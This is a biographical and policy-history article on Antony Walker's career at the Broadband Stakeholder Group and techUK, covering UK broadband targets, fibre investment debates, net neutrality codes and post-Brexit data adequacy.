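# Antony Walker: from the Broadband Stakeholder Group to deputy CEO of techUK

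## Brussels and the first years of the Broadband Stakeholder Group, 1994–2006

Antony Walker is deputy chief executive of techUK, the trade association of the British technology industry, and oversees its policy work. techUK's staff page, *Our Team*, still listed him in the post in 2026. Throughout his career he has worked as a link between technology companies and the British government, first on broadband and later on digital regulation and artificial intelligence. He joined techUK's predecessor, Intellect, in July 2012 and helped lead the launch of techUK the following year. Before that he worked for about eleven years at the Broadband Stakeholder Group (BSG), a forum of industry and government that advised ministers on broadband.

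Companies pay a trade association to represent their shared interests to government. techUK has more than 1,100 member companies, over half of them small or fast-growing firms, and a staff of just over 100. An advisory group has a different job because its members need not share an interest. The Broadband Stakeholder Group (BSG) brought together network operators, content companies, broadband users and consumer representatives. In its 2007 response to the *ERG Consultation Document on Regulatory Principles of NGA*, a paper by European telecoms regulators, the BSG called itself a "critical friend" of government and noted that two departments and the regulator were directly represented on it. In the BSG's *Consultation response to Ofcom's Strategic Review of Digital Communications* (2015), its staff set out the differing views of its sponsors where they disagreed, and did not argue for one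 industry position.

Walker took a history degree at Aberdeen and a master's in European studies at Leuven, then worked in Brussels for six years. According to techUK, he followed and wrote about telecoms for the American Chamber of Commerce and worked as a consultant on EU social and environmental policy. *Antony Walker*, a biography from Cambridge University's Centre for Science and Policy, which later made him a policy fellow, names the European Commission as his consultancy client. The Org's compiled career profile, also titled *Antony Walker*, lists him as a communications officer at the Chamber from 1994 to 1997 and at The Rowland Company from 1997 to 1999. If those dates are right, none of the three biographies accounts for a gap of more than a year before the BSG began.

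### Copper lines and a target for 2005

In 2001 most British internet users still dialled up over an ordinary telephone line, at about 56 kilobits per second. Broadband was always on and, in its usual consumer form, roughly nine times faster. It reached homes mainly through cable television networks and the copper wires that BT, the former state telephone company, ran from its exchanges to customers' premises. *Broadband Internet Access* (2002), a briefing from the UK Parliament's science and technology office, explains that equipment at each end of the copper line lets it carry data faster, a technique called ADSL, but only within about 5.5 kilometres of a converted exchange. Optical fibre can carry far more data. Operators already used it in the core of their networks and for many businesses, but the cost had kept it out of homes.

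Regulation was central to broadband because BT owned the copper lines. A competitor could resell BT's wholesale broadband, or it could use what the industry called local loop unbundling, installing its own equipment in BT's exchanges and upgrading individual lines itself. Oftel, then the telecoms regulator, policed the terms. The government was already planning to merge Oftel and four other regulators into Ofcom, today's UK communications regulator, which had taken over by January 2004.

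On 13 February 2001 the government published *UK online: the broadband future*, according to Hansard's *Written Answers* (2001). It aimed for "the most extensive and competitive broadband market in the G7 by 2005". Public Finance's *Broadband funds tackle digital divide* (2001) compared the new £30 million fund with £1.19 billion in Sweden and £96 million in Ireland. Patricia Hewitt, the e-minister, replied that the government should not spend heavily on something the market would do anyway. The fund was for places outside the cities, where she feared a split between "have-nets and have-nots".

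The February paper also committed the government to creating a stakeholder group to work out how to reach the target. According to Parliament's briefing, the group was established in April 2001 and reported to the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI). However, the trade magazine Computing dated its formation to February, and Hansard records Lord Falconer referring to it by name on 8 March, when he answered for the government.

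Hewitt was the e-minister when the government announced the group. Douglas Alexander was answering for the policy by April 2002, and Stephen Timms came after him. According to Hansard, Timms said in a May 2003 debate that he had been appointed "a year ago this month", which was more than a year after the BSG began. Some later accounts name him as the minister who created the group, but he could not have done so in the post in which he worked with it.

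### Members, money and Walker's post

Timms told MPs in June 2002 that the group had 250 members, according to Hansard. Pinsent Masons' *BT told to accelerate broadband roll out* describes it as an open industry forum and reports a meeting at which Alexander pressed BT to follow the cable companies and cut its prices, wholesale as well as retail. A minister could thus use the BSG to put pressure on the largest company in the market in front of its competitors, which a trade association would have found awkward to host.

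According to the television trade magazine Broadcast, public money covered only a third of the group's funding by early 2005. Industry sponsors provided much of the rest. In January 2004, according to Hansard, Timms told the Conservative MP Michael Fabricant, who had asked about plans for a replacement body, that the DTI was reviewing how the BSG's work should continue. A year later the Conservative leadership put the group on a list of public bodies and regulations to cut. The group survived both the review and the proposed cut. It is unclear where it had its offices in these years. ISPreview's *New Chair Joins the UK's Broadband Stakeholder Group Think-Tank* (2021) mentions that techUK was housing it by 2021, but that is weak evidence for the early period.

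Walker's first title is also uncertain. The techUK and Cambridge biographies both refer to his "setting up the BSG", though the Cambridge one also says that the government set it up. Both can be true if ministers ordered the group and Walker built it, but neither biography dates his appointment as chief executive. The Org dates it to May 2001 but gives no source. The firmest early evidence is Accountancy Age's *Blair promises Broadband revolution*, which quotes "Anthony Walker, chief executive of the Broadband Stakeholder Group". The article is undated, but it says the government was still setting up a purchasing task force at the DTI. *BSG Turns Focus Toward Wireless* (MarkJ, 2003), from March 2003, mentions that task force by name. Walker was therefore chief executive by about the start of 2003, and quite possibly from the beginning.

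From 2002 Walker worked under a part-time chair, Keith Todd, a former chief executive of the computer company ICL. Todd was the group's public face and presented its annual reports. Both biographies credit Walker with writing several major reports to government, but do not name them. The group published these in its own name after negotiation among companies that disagreed, so their recommendations are not reliable evidence of Walker's own views. The only evidence of those views from these years is a few press quotations.

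### Sixteen recommendations and the government's answers

The group's first task was to decide what the target meant, because "extensive" and "competitive" had no agreed measure. In October 2001 the Earl of Northesk asked in the House of Lords whether ministers intended to judge success by the availability of broadband rather than by how many people bought it. Lord Macdonald replied that the government had asked the BSG to advise on measures (Hansard).

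The result appeared in the Office of the e-Envoy's *Broadband Strategy* (2001), which the government published on 3 December. The BSG and the consultancy Analysys had settled on six indicators, and the government combined five of them into two indices:

| Index | What went into it |
|---|---|
| Extensiveness | Share of the population with access to an affordable service; size of the group "half-way" to broadband, such as households with flat-rate internet or digital television |
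| Competitiveness | Regulation; choice of suppliers and technologies; price |

Take-up, the sixth indicator, was in neither index. Officials assumed it would follow once market conditions were right. Leaving it out is defensible, since a government can influence market conditions more directly than purchases, but it meant that Britain could in principle meet the target with few people online.

The BSG had submitted its report in November, with sixteen recommendations. The report's main argument was that no single measure would transform the market. More users would attract better content, which would attract more users, and the growing demand would justify building further. The government accepted almost all of this reasoning but was much less willing to provide funding.

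The sharpest disagreement was over tax. Telecoms share prices had collapsed, companies had little capital, and the BSG wanted fiscal incentives to make investment in networks cheaper. Ministers refused because they saw no "clear evidence of market failure" large enough to justify the cost. They also turned down grants to help small businesses buy broadband content and applications, arguing that these firms did not see the benefit and that price was not the main obstacle. A proposed fund for developing content also met a legal objection, because the version the BSG recommended might have been unlawful state aid.

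The government was more receptive to cheaper ideas. It agreed to simplify licences for satellite equipment, to consult builders on putting cable ducts in all new buildings, and to pilot a brokerage service through which people in one area could register demand together. It also agreed that Ofcom should make appropriate use of self-regulation, meaning rules that companies write and accept voluntarily, while taking account of limits that the BSG itself had pointed out. The group therefore had reservations about self-regulation in 2001, although voluntary codes later became a large part of Walker's work there.

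### Shared fibre and public purchasing

In an interim report in June 2002, the BSG examined the areas that the market was not serving. About two-thirds of British households could get cable or ADSL broadband, but in rural areas fewer than 5% could. The BSG divided the country into four kinds of area: those with competing suppliers, those with one supplier, those where a supplier might come if the incentives improved, and those where none was likely to come. It proposed political solutions for the last kind because it considered access there a matter for public policy, not industry.

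In November 2002 the group went further. Lightwave's *UK telcos 'must adopt' same broadband approach* (2002) reported that Todd would recommend a "civil utility infrastructure", in which local authorities or private organisations would build high-capacity fibre networks across the country for telecoms companies to share. The reasoning resembles that for roads or water pipes. Digging is the expensive part, so a single network open to all would avoid the cost of several companies digging up the same street, and could still leave customers a choice of service providers. PacketFront, which was working on a network of this type near Stockholm and had a commercial interest in selling them, welcomed the idea.

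The proposal conflicted with government policy. A year earlier ministers had endorsed infrastructure sharing in principle, but had left it to companies to propose schemes within competition law, and none had done so. Ministers regarded competition between separate cable and copper networks as one of Britain's strengths. In February 2004 Timms still told MPs that the strategy rested on competition "at all levels in the value chain", including networks (Hansard). A narrower kind of sharing followed in 2006, when BT created Openreach under an agreement with Ofcom. This separate division had to give rival operators equal access to BT's existing local copper network, but the arrangement did not involve building the new fibre.

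The BSG got more of what it wanted on public purchasing. The public sector was spending about £1.7 billion a year on communications, mostly through separate contracts. The group had recommended pooling this demand so that a school, a surgery and a library in one district could together offer a supplier enough business to justify extending its network there. Tony Blair, then prime minister, announced the DTI task force for this purpose and promised every school a broadband connection by 2006.

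Walker's comments to Accountancy Age are his earliest substantial public argument in this record. He said that Blair had "recognised the power of government as a procurer of services", and that combined public demand could draw a supplier into an area it would otherwise avoid. He was arguing for intervention through the market, with the state acting as a large customer rather than as a builder or a source of subsidy. Parliament's briefing had recorded doubts about the idea in July 2002. Even pooled demand might be too small in remote places, and some providers wanted the government to guarantee future orders before they invested. In March 2003 the BSG itself warned that ministers could miss their own targets unless they moved faster on joint purchasing and rural wireless broadband.

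By 2004 the group's attention was moving from coverage to use and investment. *BT Welcomes Latest BSG Report* (MarkJ, 2004) reproduces a statement in which BT praised the group's annual report that January and concluded from it that regulation must encourage companies such as BT to invest. In early 2005 Philip Graf, a former newspaper executive who had reviewed the BBC's online services for the government, replaced Todd, and content became more prominent. Ofcom was then considering a "public service publisher", a new publicly minded provider of programmes and other material. Walker told *Broadcast* that "everything should be on the table", including a broadband-only version. Graf left for Ofcom at the end of the year, and the BSG had no chair until February 2007. Walker was therefore its most senior figure when it turned to fibre in late 2006 and began the work behind its 2007 report *Pipe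 Dreams?*.

### Whether Britain met the target

The government's first assessment, in December 2001, ranked Britain's broadband market fifth in the G7 for extensiveness and fourth for competitiveness. Fewer than 1% of households had broadband, and a chart in the UK Government's *Modern markets* shows Britain last in the G7 for take-up in June 2001.

Critics disagreed with the BSG about the cause. In SCL's *Broadband Britain* (2002), the communications lawyer Anneliese Reinhold argued that official efforts had gone largely into stimulating demand while, in the view of many, the real fault lay in regulation. Of 50 operators that had set out to unbundle BT's lines, five remained, and they had taken over 150 lines. *Broadband Britain*, published by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, also blamed regulation but doubted that unbundling could work even if Oftel enforced it well,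 because only a quarter of BT's exchanges could economically support two competitors. By July 2002 competitors had unbundled about 600 of 28 million lines, which gives these critics some support. The BSG had also asked for more competition on BT's lines, but its June 2002 report treated take-up as the key to further growth.

There was also pessimism in official circles. A leaked report covered by Out-Law, a legal news service, forecast that Britain would be a middle-ranking broadband nation in 2005 even if the government accepted all the BSG's proposals.

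Broadband then grew faster than the early figures suggested. Britain had about 180,000 broadband lines in September 2001 and a million in October 2002, and Timms expected the second million to take about nine months. Price cuts explain part of this growth, including BT's 40% cut to its main residential wholesale price in April 2002. By January 2004, BT reported that ADSL would soon reach exchanges serving 90% of homes and businesses, and that Britain had overtaken France and Italy in adoption. BT had an interest in reporting progress, but the official counts also show an upward trend.

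The best-known complaint that the BSG had failed came in about 2009, in a post on the telecoms blog trefor.net titled *Broadband Stakeholder Group Not Very Helpful*. It cited a "broadband leadership" table from Oxford University's business school that ranked Britain 25th in the world and fifth in the G7, behind Japan, the United States, Canada and France but ahead of Germany and Italy. This was short of first place, but the table describes the market about four years after the deadline. The post also described the BSG's purpose as leadership in "penetration and connectivity", although take-up had never counted towards the official target. A fair verdict on the target would need the 2005 scores on the government's two indices. The other evidence supports a strong recovery from last place in take-up, but gives no sign that Britain led the G7 on that measure.

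## Fibre investment and net neutrality, 2007–2012

By 2007 nearly all of Britain could get some form of broadband over copper, and the BSG turned to what should replace it. Next generation access replaces some or all of the copper line between exchange and home with optical fibre. Fibre to the cabinet runs as far as the box in the street and leaves the last stretch of copper in place. Fibre to the home replaces the whole line, which is faster and more reliable but requires far more digging.

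The group published its main report on the subject, *Pipe Dreams?*, in April 2007. Marsden (2008), in *UK Broadband Stakeholder Group proposed policy*, lists Walker, Malcolm Taylor and Vicky Read as the report's authors and reproduces its nine recommendations. Because Walker is a named author, the report is better evidence of his thinking than the group's unsigned papers, although the text still had to be acceptable to companies with conflicting interests.

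### The argument of *Pipe Dreams?*

The report forecast that demand for bandwidth would keep growing as new services appeared. BT was about to upgrade its exchanges to ADSL2+, which could deliver 24 megabits per second over copper, but only to customers very close to an exchange. BT estimated that half of users would get 8 megabits or more. Later in 2007 Walker signed a response to European regulators that consisted largely of extracts from the report. In it the Broadband Stakeholder Group predicted that speeds would vary from place to place, between 1 and 24 megabits, and doubted that the existing network could meet demand in the medium to long term.

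The harder question was who would pay for a new network. The paper distinguished the public value of fibre, its worth to society and the economy, from its private value to investors. If a fast line lets a patient see a specialist by video, the health service saves money and the patient saves a journey, but the network operator collects only the monthly subscription. Fibre could therefore be worth building for the country but still be a poor investment for any company.

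Flat-rate pricing made this worse. A customer on an "all you can eat" tariff pays the same for a few emails as for an evening of video, although the video costs the operator more to carry. The operator therefore gains by restraining use and has little reason to build capacity for it. The paper described this as rational for each company but damaging to everyone else, because it would break the cycle of content, use and investment that the BSG had described in its 2001 report. It called for business models that earned money from the usage that imposed costs, possibly by charging content and application companies for carrying their traffic. That idea connects the fibre debate to the later argument over net neutrality, and the paper asked for models that would also ease concerns about operators blocking or degrading other companies' services.

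Civil works, chiefly digging and laying ducts, could make up 70% of the capital cost. The report cited an estimate of €14 billion for taking fibre to the homes of 90% of British households. In France, operators could reduce costs by using sewers and other existing routes, but the BSG doubted that regulators could simply order companies to share ducts in Britain, where many ducts were old, congested and badly mapped. It still found the idea of a shared civil infrastructure "compelling", five years after Todd had proposed one. However, few companies had found a business case for it without public money.

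High costs also created a problem for Ofcom. If it applied its existing rules to fibre, obliging the builder to open the network to rivals on regulated terms, investment might no longer be worthwhile. If it imposed no obligations, the builder might end up with a monopoly. The United States, Canada and Hong Kong had relaxed their rules and seen investment speed up, but the BSG pointed out that each had strong competition from cable. It thought Britain should be more cautious, regulating relatively lightly while networks were small and experimental, then encouraging wholesale access, and requiring it if necessary, once operators were building at scale.

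The Broadband Stakeholder Group advised the state not to subsidise construction for the time being. A year later, in a passage quoted in IT Pro's *Wait to deploy next-gen broadband, report says*, the group again explained that the market was in a "pre-investment phase" and that the risks of intervening outweighed the risks of holding back. Nobody yet knew where companies would build unaided, so public money might pay for networks that companies would have built anyway, or deter private investors. The group did expect public support to become necessary in places where the market persistently failed.

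Meanwhile the government could remove obstacles it had created. Companies needed permission to dig up streets and paid business rates, a tax on commercial property, on fibre in use. The paper called the rating system "a strong financial disincentive" to using fibre already in the ground.

The nine recommendations fall into four groups:

- **Evidence and targets.** Industry, academics and government should agree a way to assess the public value of broadband. Ofcom should coordinate the monitoring of demand for bandwidth. The government should aim to keep Britain in the top quarter of OECD countries in 2012 for the quality and reach of its broadband, using a basket of measures like the one the BSG had helped design in 2001.
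- **Investment and regulation.** Companies should explore new commercial models, and Ofcom should set out its regulatory principles within 12 months.
- **Building costs.** Stakeholders should study access to existing ducts and similar infrastructure, while the government simplified street works and planning and reviewed the rates on fibre.
- **Public provision.** Government and industry should work out and test efficient forms of public intervention, and Ofcom should reconsider universal service, which then guaranteed only "functional internet access".

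### Costs, benefits and the advice to wait

The BSG followed the report with three commissioned studies in 2008 and published the first two at a conference on 9 June. Plum Consulting wrote a framework for weighing the costs and benefits of fibre, and Analysys Mason examined public broadband schemes in Britain and abroad. *Next-Gen Broadband for 80% of UK Homes to Cost £16bn* (MarkJ, 2008) quotes Plum's main assumptions, which were that networks would reach the 80% of the population who lived in towns and cities, and that fibre to the cabinet would take five years to build and fibre to the home ten or more.

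The £16 billion was the upper estimate. The BSG said that the long-term benefits could exceed it, but gave no comparable headline figure for them. The Ofcom Consumer Panel's *What is the value of next generation broadband?* (2008) summarised the study, which the panel had helped to fund. Plum had given indicative values for some benefits, including remote working and the traffic and emissions it might save, but nobody could yet quantify the full benefit precisely. The panel also cautioned that the cost estimates relied heavily on American experience.

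"It matters more to do this right than to do it now," Walker said, arguing that Britain could learn from other countries and would lose little in the short term by waiting. But he added that the country could be losing out if widespread deployment had not happened within "perhaps three to five years". He also warned that the market might not reach some areas, which could create a new digital divide.

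Analysys Mason's September study gave British costs for the whole country. thinkbroadband's *Full fibre to home could cost £28.8billion* reported three options:

| Technology | Speed | National cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre to the cabinet | 30–100 Mbit/s | £5.1 billion |
| Fibre to the home, with up to 32 homes sharing a fibre | 80 Mbit/s–1 Gbit/s | £24.5 billion |
| Fibre to the home, with a dedicated fibre for each home | 1 Gbit/s | £28.8 billion |

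Both estimates for fibre to the home were far above the €14 billion in *Pipe Dreams?*, even allowing for the expense of the last tenth of homes. Geography accounted for much of the cost. Bringing fibre to the cabinet for the final 16% of households would cost £1.8 billion, 35% of the total. The market could probably justify dedicated fibre for about two-thirds of the population, according to The Register's *Digital divide looms again over superfast broadband for all* (2008). The BSG calculated that fibre to the cabinet, though cheaper to build, would cost more to run than BT's copper network, whereas a full-fibre network would cost 30% less. Once an operator had installed fibre to the cabinet, it would also have less to gain from a second upgrade, since few applications needed the extra speed.

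The government had asked the BSG for this work to inform a review by Francesco Caio, a telecoms executive. In *The Next Phase of Broadband UK*, Caio (2008) similarly judged the case for major state intervention "weak at best". He recommended removing obstacles through better coordination of street works, clearer guidance on business rates and permission to string fibre overhead. Caio also consulted operators, broadcasters and Ofcom, but he used the BSG's numbers to estimate that a 10% cut in civil works could save about £1 billion on a full-fibre network for 80% of the population.

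### A compromise among incumbents?

Some critics thought the BSG's caution reflected its membership. informitv's *Broadband Britain remains a pipe dream rather than a vision* (2008) pointed out that the group's members included BT, Virgin Media, Tiscali, Carphone Warehouse and BSkyB, all leading broadband providers with "a vested interest in the existing broadband market". At the June conference it described, Rachel Clark, a director at the business department, saw no evidence of "huge incremental value" in high-speed networks. Ashley Highfield of the BBC called her department's position "quite amazing", to applause, and worried that the BSG was giving everyone permission to do nothing for 18 months.

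The Communications Management Association, which represented business users of telecoms, made a milder version of the complaint in a commentary on *Pipe Dreams?*. Comms Business' *Pipe dreams CMA comment on UK broadband* attributed the report's lack of surprises to the need to accommodate tensions between stakeholders, and repeated a description of the report, made at its launch, as "almost Hugh Grant". The association read the seventh recommendation as a call for public intervention that the group could not make openly, but welcomed the recommendations on universal service and on barriers to fibre.

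Others objected to the substance. Fierce Network's *Upgrading UK's broadband would cost £16bn* called the June report "woolly" and blamed an over-reliance on market forces. Satellite Today (2007) complained that *Pipe Dreams?* had dismissed satellite. The ONE-Manchester Digital Challenge Partnership, a group of public and community bodies, told Ofcom in its *Response to the Ofcom Consultation on "Future Broadband"* that investment had to start immediately. The Consumer Panel accepted that private companies should do most of the building, but rejected the argument from weak demand. It argued that consumers could hardly show willingness to pay for services that nobody yet offered, and that ten years earlier they would not have shown it for ordinary broadband either.

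The charge of vested interest is plausible, but it does not explain everything the BSG did. Delay suited BT, which had long argued that it could not make a business case for national fibre, and it suited rivals that had just spent money on equipment for BT's copper lines. But in *BSG response to Ofcom's consultation on Future Broadband*, written between the two sets of reports, the group told Ofcom that the regulator was "probably overly cautious" about the need for fibre and that investment was becoming timely for some operators in some places. It also pressed Ofcom for quick decisions on prices and wholesale products, which it would have had little reason to do if it had only wanted delay.

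### What happened to the networks

BT announced its investment on 15 July 2008, five weeks after Walker advised waiting. According to Ofcom's *Delivering super-fast broadband in the UK*, the company planned to spend £1.5 billion on faster broadband for up to ten million homes by 2012, mostly using fibre to the cabinet and mostly towards the end of the period. Virgin Media was already upgrading its cable network to 50 megabits per second. Ofcom calculated that the two plans would together reach less than half the population and that their coverage would often overlap.

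Public money followed sooner than *Pipe Dreams?* might have suggested. By 2012 the government had allocated £530 million, through the Broadband Delivery UK programme, to areas the market would not serve. That year Ofcom found that superfast broadband was available to about 65% of premises, so Walker's three-to-five-year condition was largely met if faster copper connections are counted. Full fibre took longer. Ofcom put its coverage at only 3% of premises in 2017 and at 78% of homes in July 2025.

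Britain thus got the cheap network roughly on time and the expensive one about a decade later. The delay does not prove the 2008 advice wrong, since Walker had not recommended waiting that long and the BSG had set out the drawbacks of running fibre only as far as the cabinet. But the group's confidence that waiting would do little harm depended on companies moving to full fibre once the uncertainty cleared, and for years they did not. Ministers were also slow to remove the barriers the group had identified. They introduced business rates relief for new full-fibre lines only from 2017, ten years after *Pipe Dreams?* had called for a review.

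### Evidence to the House of Lords

Walker returned to those barriers in his last weeks at the BSG. Parliament scheduled him and the group's chairman, Richard Hooper, to appear before the House of Lords Communications Committee on 13 June 2012. The committee was questioning the government's whole approach and wanted public policy to focus on bringing open fibre hubs within reach of every community, so that any company or local group could build the final connections from them.

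Walker's most specific point was about poles. Stringing fibre between them avoids digging, and Caio had cited figures from the equipment maker Cisco suggesting that overhead lines could cut the cost in eight English cities from £1,200 to £400 per home passed. Four years later, Walker told the House of Lords Communications Committee that the planning system was "one of the biggest barriers" to using poles. He described the consultation required for new or existing poles as "pretty onerous and off putting to investors". That consultation matters to residents, who have to live with the view, and Caio had wanted to keep it, along with constraints in sensitive areas. The committee's report, *Broadband for all*, quoted Walker and urged the government to consider reforming both planning and street works. The government relaxed the planning rules for broadband poles and cabinets in England in 2013.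 The change can't be credited to Walker alone, because BT and Vodafone had complained to the committee about similar delays.

He also warned the peers about public networks. Digital Region, a publicly backed company, had built fibre to the cabinet across South Yorkshire, and in late 2007 the BSG had cited the project as a sign that investment was becoming timely. By 2012 Walker was saying the network had "failed" to attract any big national internet provider. Large providers did not want to connect their ordering and fault-repair systems to many small networks, each with its own procedures and technical standards. The committee used the case to argue for common open standards to make it easier for providers to sell services on small networks.

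The peers were also concerned about BT's dominance. Of the nine companies that had originally bid for places in the government's programme, only BT and Fujitsu remained, and Fujitsu was reportedly withdrawing. Hooper called broadband "an industry of scale". *Pipe Dreams?* had also expected only a few large operators, but the committee partly blamed the programme's design, which favoured companies with national reach and reliable existing revenue.

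### Two voluntary codes

Traffic management is an internet provider's practice of slowing, prioritising or restricting some kinds of traffic. Some of it is uncontroversial, such as giving voice calls priority over large downloads at busy times. But a provider that also sells telephone calls or television could use the same tools against competitors such as Skype or the BBC's iPlayer. Net neutrality is the principle that providers should not block or discriminate between lawful content and services. British ministers preferred self-regulation to a new law, and the BSG was a natural place to negotiate the terms because its participants included both network operators and content companies.

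The first code, published in March 2011, dealt only with disclosure. BSkyB, BT, O2, TalkTalk, Three, Virgin Media and Vodafone agreed to explain how they managed traffic and to publish a table of key facts for each broadband product in a common format. Caio had proposed in 2008 that Ofcom make such disclosure compulsory. He reasoned that customers who knew what they were getting might pay more for better capacity, and so give operators a reason to invest. *Pipe Dreams?* made a similar argument about pricing.

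The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, objected that transparency did nothing to stop discrimination. A provider could block a rival service and still comply with the code by disclosing the block. Disclosure works only if customers read the tables, understand them and can switch to a better provider, and a customer in the middle of a long contract could not easily switch.

The Open Internet Code of July 2012 went further. Its signatories accepted that full and open internet access should be the norm and agreed not to single out and degrade particular companies' content or applications. They could still manage congestion and block content when the law required it. They could also sell restricted products, such as a cheap mobile tariff without internet calls, if they explained the restrictions and did not market the product as "internet access".

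BT, BSkyB, TalkTalk, O2, Three, KCOM, Plusnet, BE, giffgaff and Tesco Mobile signed the code at the start. Virgin Media, Vodafone and Everything Everywhere, the mobile company later called EE, refused. Virgin Media considered the principles too open to misinterpretation, and Vodafone objected to the restriction on the term "internet access". Everything Everywhere thought it too early to judge how a code would affect customers. Their refusals showed the main weakness of self-regulation, which was that the companies most likely to find a rule inconvenient could decline it.

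techUK's biography credits Walker with leading the code's development. Pamela Learmonth was the BSG's chief executive when the group launched it, in the same month that Walker joined Intellect. The two facts are compatible, since the negotiations had begun well before the handover, but the credit for getting the final text signed cannot be his alone.

The three companies signed the code in January 2015, so it then covered all the major providers. It had operated in that form for little more than a year when a European Union regulation on open internet access, adopted in November 2015, began to apply on 30 April 2016. Providers were now legally required to treat traffic equally, with exceptions for reasonable traffic management, legal requirements, network security and exceptional congestion.

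Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, and Ofcom enforces them. In October 2023 it issued guidance that gave providers more room to sell premium-quality packages, manage traffic at busy times and exempt some services from data allowances. Providers still cannot charge content companies for carrying their traffic, which *Pipe Dreams?* had suggested as one way to raise revenue for fibre. Ofcom said it had not seen enough evidence to justify such charges and that any change in the law was a matter for the government and Parliament.

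## Intellect, techUK and digital regulation, from 2012

Walker moved from the Broadband Stakeholder Group to Intellect, a trade association, in July 2012. The group had included government officials as well as companies, and it could publish a disagreement without resolving it. At Intellect, Walker needed positions that most members would support, and ministers could take what he said as the industry's view.

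### From Intellect to techUK

Two older trade bodies, one for electronics companies and the other for software and computer services firms, merged to form Intellect. Pitcher's *New name, new outlook* dates the merger to 2003 and reports that many people saw the result as "slow to react and inward facing". Julian David, who had spent 28 years at IBM, became director general in March 2012, with instructions to examine closely where the association stood. He concluded that members valued its work but that it was poorly connected to parts of a growing sector. Walker joined four months after David.

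The business secretary, Vince Cable, launched techUK in November 2013. According to Computer Weekly's *Intellect relaunches as TechUK and targets 500,000 new UK IT jobs*, the group had about 800 members but wanted to speak for the whole technology sector. It planned to help 1,000 companies export for the first time and to bring coding clubs to a quarter of primary schools by 2015. Silicon UK's *Vince Cable Launches techUK Campaign for 500k More British Tech Jobs* adds that techUK also aimed to help government, which had no technology ministry, focus on technology.

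The headline promise was over 500,000 new jobs by 2020. Computer Weekly's *TechUK CEO Julian David on 10 years of change in UK IT* gives techUK's own figures, in which employment in the sector rose from 1.3 million to nearly two million in the ten years to 2023. The increase is larger than the target, but the 2023 figure is from three years after the deadline, and the sector could have grown as much without a relaunched trade association.

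Walker's exact role in the relaunch is unclear. The Centre for Science and Policy says he "led the organisation's transformation", but its profile of his chief executive, *Julian David*, credits David in almost the same words. The biography on techUK's website says more modestly that Walker "played a lead role" in the launch. That version fits best with his position as David's deputy and with press coverage in which David explained the change. None of these biographies says which parts of the work Walker did.

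### Members and common positions

techUK had about 950 members by May 2018 and more than 1,000 by 2023. Its members employ an estimated 800,000-plus people in Britain, according to DigitalEurope's *Julian David*. Unlike the BSG, which had been partly publicly funded, techUK was "private sector funded" at its launch, according to UKTN's *Tech trade body relaunches to connect clusters across Britain* (2013).

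Members of techUK work out positions in groups. The main policy group is open to every member and exists partly to "build industry consensus", according to techUK's *Public Policy Group*. Working groups deal with narrower subjects such as data, fraud and digital regulation, and their members may see draft policy documents before publication. Steering boards sit above them, and some have restricted membership. Companies elect the council on central government, and techUK invites firms to join the one for growing companies.

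Walker told peers in 2017 that techUK had spoken with and interviewed hundreds of members since the Brexit referendum, and that close adherence to EU data law was "absolutely the majority view". Presumably a minority disagreed, but he did not describe their arguments. The BSG's practice of setting out its sponsors' differences would have made the minority view clearer.

Walker is on the senior leadership team and has overall responsibility for policy. The policy and public affairs staff cover skills, the digital economy, digital regulation, data and AI, and relations with the nations and regions. Specialists often speak for techUK in their own fields, so Walker may be responsible for a position he did not write. For example, when the government published its Online Harms White Paper in April 2019, Vinous Ali, then head of policy, responded for techUK (techUK, 2019).

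An association with such a mixed membership can be accused of speaking for its largest companies, which have more staff to send to working groups and more at stake in many of the rules. In a response to Ofcom, techUK acknowledged that its members included platforms subject to the Online Safety Act. It usually answers the accusation by saying that most of its members are small or medium-sized firms, but a count of members shows little about who has influence, and the sizes of their subscriptions would be better evidence.

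In 2018 Walker told the House of Lords that he was "not convinced" competition authorities had paid enough attention to large companies buying potential rivals, a view unwelcome to the largest technology companies. He also warned that regulation could entrench established platforms if new entrants could not afford to comply. That argument could help small firms, but it is also convenient for a large platform that wants fewer rules.

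### The Broadband Stakeholder Group after Walker

techUK housed Walker's old organisation, the BSG, which continued under other leaders as what ISPreview called a neutral forum for internet providers, regulators and mobile operators. techUK also hosted and provided resources for the new UK Spectrum Policy Forum, which brought together about 70 interested parties to discuss the use of radio frequencies. techUK therefore lobbied for its members while hosting bodies that were supposed to hear every side.

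Stephanie Liston, a lawyer who had held senior posts at BT and Ofcom, became the BSG's chair in March 2021. In June 2022 the group reorganised as the Digital Connectivity Forum, headed by Alex Mather. Fibre Provider's *Digital Connectivity Forum spawns from Broadband Stakeholder Group* (2022) lists the government's digital department, BT, the BBC, techUK and several newer companies building fibre networks among the forum's sponsors. The forum was to be neutral between technologies and give more attention to content and how networks distribute it, with separate working groups for content and infrastructure. Walker had dealt with the relationship between content and networks in *Pipe Dreams?*, but he had no formal role in the announcement.

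### Data flows after Brexit

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU, which Britain was about to leave. The simplest solution was an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission certifies that a country protects data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Companies can then send data there without special arrangements.

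Walker argued for this before a House of Lords sub-committee on 15 March 2017. He said that without adequacy, British firms would face more paperwork, higher legal costs and uncertainty, and would be at a disadvantage against competitors inside the EU. The transcript is the Select Committee on the European Union's *The EU Data Protection Package* (2017). Burns, in *How to make a success of Brexit*, quotes him telling another Lords hearing that businesses "fully accept the outcome of the referendum".

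He then went through the alternatives:

- **Standard contractual clauses** are ready-made terms that the sender and receiver of data both sign. Small firms would need legal advice and would have to persuade customers to sign new contracts. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems was also challenging the clauses, and the case could reach the EU's highest court.
- **Binding corporate rules** allow transfers within a group of companies once regulators approve them. Walker knew of one very large company that had been trying to get approval for more than five years.
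- **Consent** from each individual was, in his view, "very unreliable" under the GDPR.

If the court struck down the clauses just as Britain left, companies could "run out of options". An adequacy decision would take about two years, so Walker wanted existing arrangements to continue in the meantime. He also warned that the Commission could examine British security and surveillance laws, which it had no power to do while Britain was a member.

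To show the scale of the problem, he cited work with the consultancy Frontier Economics in which the most digital parts of the economy accounted for about 16% of national output, 24% of exports and three million jobs. These figures included industries that use digital technology heavily as well as those that produce it. They measure how much of the economy depended on data and do not estimate what Britain would lose without an adequacy decision.

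Lord Soley, who had voted to remain, put the opposing case, arguing that you either "run in front or you run behind" and that a country that had helped to write Europe's rules could set a global standard of its own. Walker replied that Britain's market was much smaller than Europe's, that companies wanted a settled framework, and that global firms were already building their processes around the GDPR. He accepted that Britain might diverge later, but only after weighing the risk to adequacy.

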